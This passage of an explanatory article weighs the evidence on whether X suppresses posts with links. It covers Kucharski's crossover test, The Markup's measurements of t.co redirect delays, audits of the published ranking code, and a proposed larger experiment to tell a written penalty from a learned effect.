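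Burack compares two of his own posts. A video got more than 585,000 views, and a link to his column on the same subject, posted an hour later, got 150,000. This comparison is even weaker evidence because the posts also differed in format and timing.

### The same text in alternating order

Adam Kucharski, a mathematical epidemiologist, ran a more careful test in late 2025. He posted a Substack link with a request to like the post "if you see it", then posted the same request five minutes later without the link. He repeated the pair in the opposite order twelve hours later, and in the original order twelve hours after that.

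This is a crossover design, in which the same subjects receive both treatments in different orders. In a medical crossover trial, some patients take the drug and then the placebo, while others do the reverse. Here the subjects were Kucharski's followers. A second post may do worse simply because people have just seen the first, so alternating the order matters.

Suppose a post normally gets 100 likes, a link reduces that by 20, and being posted second reduces it by 10. When the post with the link goes first, it gets 80 likes and the one without gets 90, a gap of 10. When it goes second, it gets 70 and the other gets 100, a gap of 30. The average gap is 20, which is the true effect of the link. Statisticians call this order (link, no link, no link, link) ABBA.

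Kucharski's third pair upset that balance, because the link came first twice and second only once. In the example, the gaps would be 10, 30 and 10, which average about 17. A fourth pair with the link second would have restored the balance.

Posts with the link got 24% fewer likes on average (p = 0.02) and 23% fewer views (p = 0.16). If Kucharski used a two-sided test on the three paired differences, the 95% intervals run from about 39% fewer to about 9% fewer likes, and from 68% fewer to 22% more views. Three pairs are also too few to show how much the difference normally varies from pair to pair, and the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times what he observed.

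Kucharski relied mainly on likes because he distrusted X's view counts. He asked everyone who saw the post to like it, which made likes a better measure of reach than usual because readers had a reason to respond without opening the link. But he also told readers in the post that he was testing link suppression, and people who had liked one copy may have ignored the next.

The effect on the ranked feed could be larger than 24%. A reader pointed out that some followers probably get a notification for every post, so they see both versions regardless of how the system ranks them. If those followers gave 30% of the likes on posts without links, the fall in likes from everyone else would be about 34%.

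Kucharski's result suggests that links still reduced his posts' reach after X had, according to Musk, stopped penalising them. The result covers only one account and one kind of link over about 24 hours, so the effect could be very different for a newspaper, or for the same account a month later.

### Timing the delay on links to rivals

In 2023 X interfered with some links in a way outsiders could measure directly. On 15 August the *Washington Post* reported that X was adding a delay of about five seconds to visits to some websites, including the *New York Times*, Reuters and rival platforms. X removed some of the delays after the article appeared. Nearly a month later, The Markup tested whether any remained.

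When someone posts a link, X replaces it with a short address on its own domain, t.co, which redirects the reader to the real page. The Markup's journalists chose 20 websites that X seemed likely to target and added a random control group of news sites, companies, nonprofits and popular domains. They found posts that linked to these sites and measured how long each redirect took, excluding the page's own loading time. They repeated the requests every hour for four days from New York, Detroit and Los Angeles.

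Links to Bluesky, Facebook, Instagram and Substack took 2,544 milliseconds on average to redirect, compared with 39 milliseconds for links to the other 59 sites. The delay stayed the same at all hours and in all three cities, so heavy traffic or a local fault can't explain it. The journalists sent the same links through another link shortener, Bitly, which redirected to the four delayed sites in less than 50 milliseconds. The cause therefore had to be in X's redirect service.

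This evidence is much stronger than any of the reach studies, because a redirect doesn't depend on followers, captions or competition from other posts. It shows that X treated links differently depending on where they led. But the delay began after a reader clicked, so the evidence doesn't show that X ranked those posts lower. X did not respond to The Markup's request for comment.

### No general link rule in the published code

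Roboin found no penalty for links in the ranking code available by October 2025, and found that the code gave them a positive weight. PPC Land also found no written rule against links in the rewritten system that X released in January 2026.

A model trained on people's reactions could still learn to rank posts with links lower. PPC Land notes that the January system predicts clicks on profiles and quoted posts but has no separate prediction for clicks on outside links. Someone who opens an article and leaves X may find the post very useful without liking, replying to or reposting it. If the model learns to predict fewer reactions to posts with links, the result could look the same from outside as a written penalty, as in the earlier example of petitions.

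This is nearly the mechanism Bier described when he denied that X deboosts links. PPC Land overstates the evidence when it says the code reveals a "sophisticated demotion mechanism", because the release shows only that a model could learn such an effect, not that X's model did. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) explains that the earlier system's ranking models ran as external services, so the 2025 code can't show whether that system penalised links either.

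By December 2026 the published code did contain a rule related to links, but it was switched off. Mick found that the rule would apply a 70% reduction to posts that attract far more link clicks than usual, if the viewer doesn't follow the account. It depends on how many people click, not on whether the post contains a link.

Other accounts of the code are less reliable. Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, told musicians in August that links to sites such as Spotify trigger automatic penalties. He quoted no code and cited only a post on another company's blog.

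### Three explanations

X may have a written rule that lowers the score of a post with a link. Its model may have learned to expect fewer reactions to such posts, and so rank a new one lower before anybody has seen it. Or the posts may simply be less appealing, so that readers react less and the posts spread less, even though the system treats each one fairly. The explanations make different predictions:

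| Test | Written rule | Learned effect | Less appealing posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early reach when a link is added to the same text | Falls | Falls | Stays the same |
| Loss among readers who usually like posts with links | Same as for others | Small or none | Small or none |
| Likes per view in a chronological feed | No difference | No difference needed | Lower with a link |
| Recovery after X changes its policy or browser | Sudden, if X removes the rule | Gradual, as the model learns | Only if readers react more |

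More than one explanation may be true. If readers forget to like posts with links, the model learns from that behaviour and may then rank a post with a link lower even when readers would have liked it.

All three explanations remain possible for the winter of 2022–23. The eightfold gap is too large to dismiss, but differences between authors may explain most of it. Musk's acknowledgement makes it unlikely that unappealing posts were the only cause in 2024. His description of a by-product fits a learned effect better than a written rule, but his later statement, "We haven't for over a year", could refer to either.

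For the period from mid-2025 to the end of that year, Bier's explanation and Kucharski's test both favour a learned effect, though Kucharski's evidence is weak. Musk and Bier deny that a written rule existed then, but the published code omitted too many settings to rule one out. A general written rule has been less likely since January 2026, because the rewritten system's published code doesn't contain one. A learned effect is still possible, but posts with links may also be less appealing to readers, and Owen's comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

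### A larger experiment

Researchers could recruit 200 accounts of different sizes, each with 30 posts ready to publish. They would randomly assign ten of each account's posts to have no link, ten to link to an outside website and ten to link to another post on X. Each account would publish one post a day, always at the same hour, and each post would appear in only one version so that it didn't compete with a copy of itself. Including links to X would let the researchers tell whether any loss of reach came from links in general or from sending readers elsewhere.

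The researchers would compare the logarithms of the views. The standard error of the average difference between two versions is

√((2σ²/k + τ²) ÷ n)

where n is the number of accounts and k is the number of posts of each version per account. σ measures how much the logarithm of views varies among one account's posts, and τ measures how much the true effect of a link varies between accounts. With σ = 1, the same variation as in the example about Colombo's pair, and τ = 0.3, the standard error is 0.038. The experiment would then have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in views of about 12%. A fall of 24%, like Kucharski's, would be more than seven standard errors from zero.

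The formula also shows why one account can't settle the question, however often it posts. With n = 1 and 2,000 posts of each version, σ adds almost nothing to the standard error, which is still about 0.3 because that account may be unusual.

The view counts would show whether links reduce reach, but not whether the cause is a written rule or a learned effect. To separate the two, the researchers could have 100 test accounts like posts with links and 100 others like the same number of posts without them. All 200 accounts would follow the recruited authors, and the researchers would record which of those authors' posts appeared in the first 100 places of each account's "For You" feed. If a written rule is the only cause, posts with links should lose about the same proportion of their appearances in both groups. If the effect is learned, the loss should be smaller or absent in the group that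 liked posts with links.

Each version would have 2,000 posts. Even if all the test accounts in a group saw the same posts, so that each post counted only once, a drop from 20% to 16% in the share of posts that appeared would be about three standard errors.

Volunteers could test the remaining explanation, lower appeal, by reading posts in a chronological feed, where scores have no influence. If they liked both versions equally often, lower appeal could not explain a loss of reach. Detecting a fall in the like rate from 5% to 4% would take about 9,000 views of each version, and more if many of the views came from the same volunteers.

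Users could also check X's own records. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a tool that shows users the labels that may limit the reach of their posts. *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that since September the tool has also shown posts that X restricted to comply with local law. If such labels appeared mainly on posts with outside links, that would suggest a written rule. Such a rule could still exist if no labels appeared, because X could lower a post's score without labelling it.

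A new experiment can't show whether X stopped penalising links before July 2025, but old posts may help because their view counts remain online. Researchers could take several hundred accounts that regularly posted both with and without links between 2024 and 2026. For each account, they could calculate the monthly ratio of views on posts with links to views on posts without them. If X removed a written penalty, the ratio should rise suddenly for most of these accounts in the same month. A gradual rise after X introduced its new browser would fit Bier's explanation better.
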